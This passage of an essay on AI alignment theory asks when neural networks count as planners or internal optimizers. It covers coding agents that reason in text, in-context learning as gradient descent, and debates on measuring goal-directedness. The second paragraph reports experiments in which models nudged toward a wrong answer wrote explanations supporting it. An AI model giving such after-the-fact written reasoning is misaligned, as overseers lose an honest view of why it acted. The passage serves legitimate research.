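Current language models don't have to fit a whole plan into their hidden activations, because they can write out their reasoning and then read it. A reader of an online discussion of Millidge's contrast noticed that models wrote better code when they described a solution first, and suggested that a model can use its own text to explore possibilities it couldn't explore internally.

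Models now routinely propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another. If a coding agent considers two repairs, predicts that one would break a different part of the program, and makes the other for that reason, it has planned, so it is an optimizer by the foresight-based definition.

The words "for that reason" matter because a model can write its reasoning after it has made the decision. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then often wrote explanations supporting it. The paper counts this as evidence of hidden planning, since the model must have had the answer before it wrote the explanation. But a model can have an answer without having compared outcomes, and in such cases the written comparison doesn't determine the choice. To check whether a coding agent's written reasoning determines its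 choice, researchers can edit out the predicted fault and see whether the agent still chooses the same repair.

Whether such an agent meets the internal-search definition depends partly on what counts as internal. The options are in text that the model writes and reads, so the search is internal only if that text counts as part of the system. The goal may also be in that text, as an instruction such as "make the program faster", but an instruction doesn't by itself give each option a score.

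### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Some networks seem to learn without any change to their weights. Demski discussed agents that faced a new set of slot machines each time, tried them and then stayed with the best. At first he took this as significant evidence that mesa-optimizers were common. Shah objected that the agents were only responding to what they observed, as a program playing Pong responds to the position of the ball.

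Demski came to think that such cases offered only a little evidence and that the boundary was blurred. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network that has learned this will predict a second wet day after the first without learning anything new. If the patterns keep changing, a network has to do something more like general learning to predict the weather well.

In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues identified a learning algorithm inside trained networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue artificial sequences. As each new input arrived, the networks adjusted their predictions in a way that corresponded to gradient descent on an objective.

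A simple case shows what such an algorithm does. Suppose the examples so far pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the network has to predict what goes with 3. It can assume that each output *y* is some number *w* times the input *x*, start with *w* = 0, and repeatedly apply

new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × the sum of (*y* − *wx*)*x* over the examples.

This gives *w* values of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. The prediction for 3 rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the correct answer, 6. The network stores *w* in its activations, so its weights don't change.

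Such a network plausibly meets the internal-search definition, because the possible values of *w* are the options and the squared error is the objective. Someone could object that the network contains only a rule for reducing the error and never calculates the error itself. Vendrov would also hesitate to call it a search, since he said a few steps of gradient descent inside a network were not very "search-like".

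A network that searches for a better prediction of the next item in a sequence, rather than for an action, doesn't meet the foresight-based definition. Taufeeque and colleagues drew a similar line when they wrote that learning of this kind "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". The Sokoban network, by contrast, compares actions it could take.

### Whether a network's goal can be measured

These verdicts all depend on how researchers describe what a network is trying to do. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

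Part of their argument concerns behaviour. Under one existing measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing some goal. A mouse that keeps heading for cheese scores highly. But the mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each of these descriptions can be divided further. If every path open to the mouse leads to the same result, aimless wandering is as good as the best strategy, so the measure can't distinguish the two.

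They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the weights to another program, which did no better than chance at identifying the task.

This experiment is weak evidence against the Sokoban findings, because a network's plans can be readable from its activations even when its goals can't be read from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's program compared the raw weights of many separate networks, while Bush and colleagues read one network's activations as it played and tested their interpretation by changing those activations.

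The objection about describing goals is more persuasive. The internal-search definition requires researchers to decide exactly what the network is scoring, but a rough description of the goal may be enough for the foresight-based definition. To show that the network planned a route for a box, Bush and colleagues did not have to decide whether its goal was to cover the targets, finish the level or collect the reward. They would need levels in which covering a target no longer finished the level or earned a reward to tell these goals apart.
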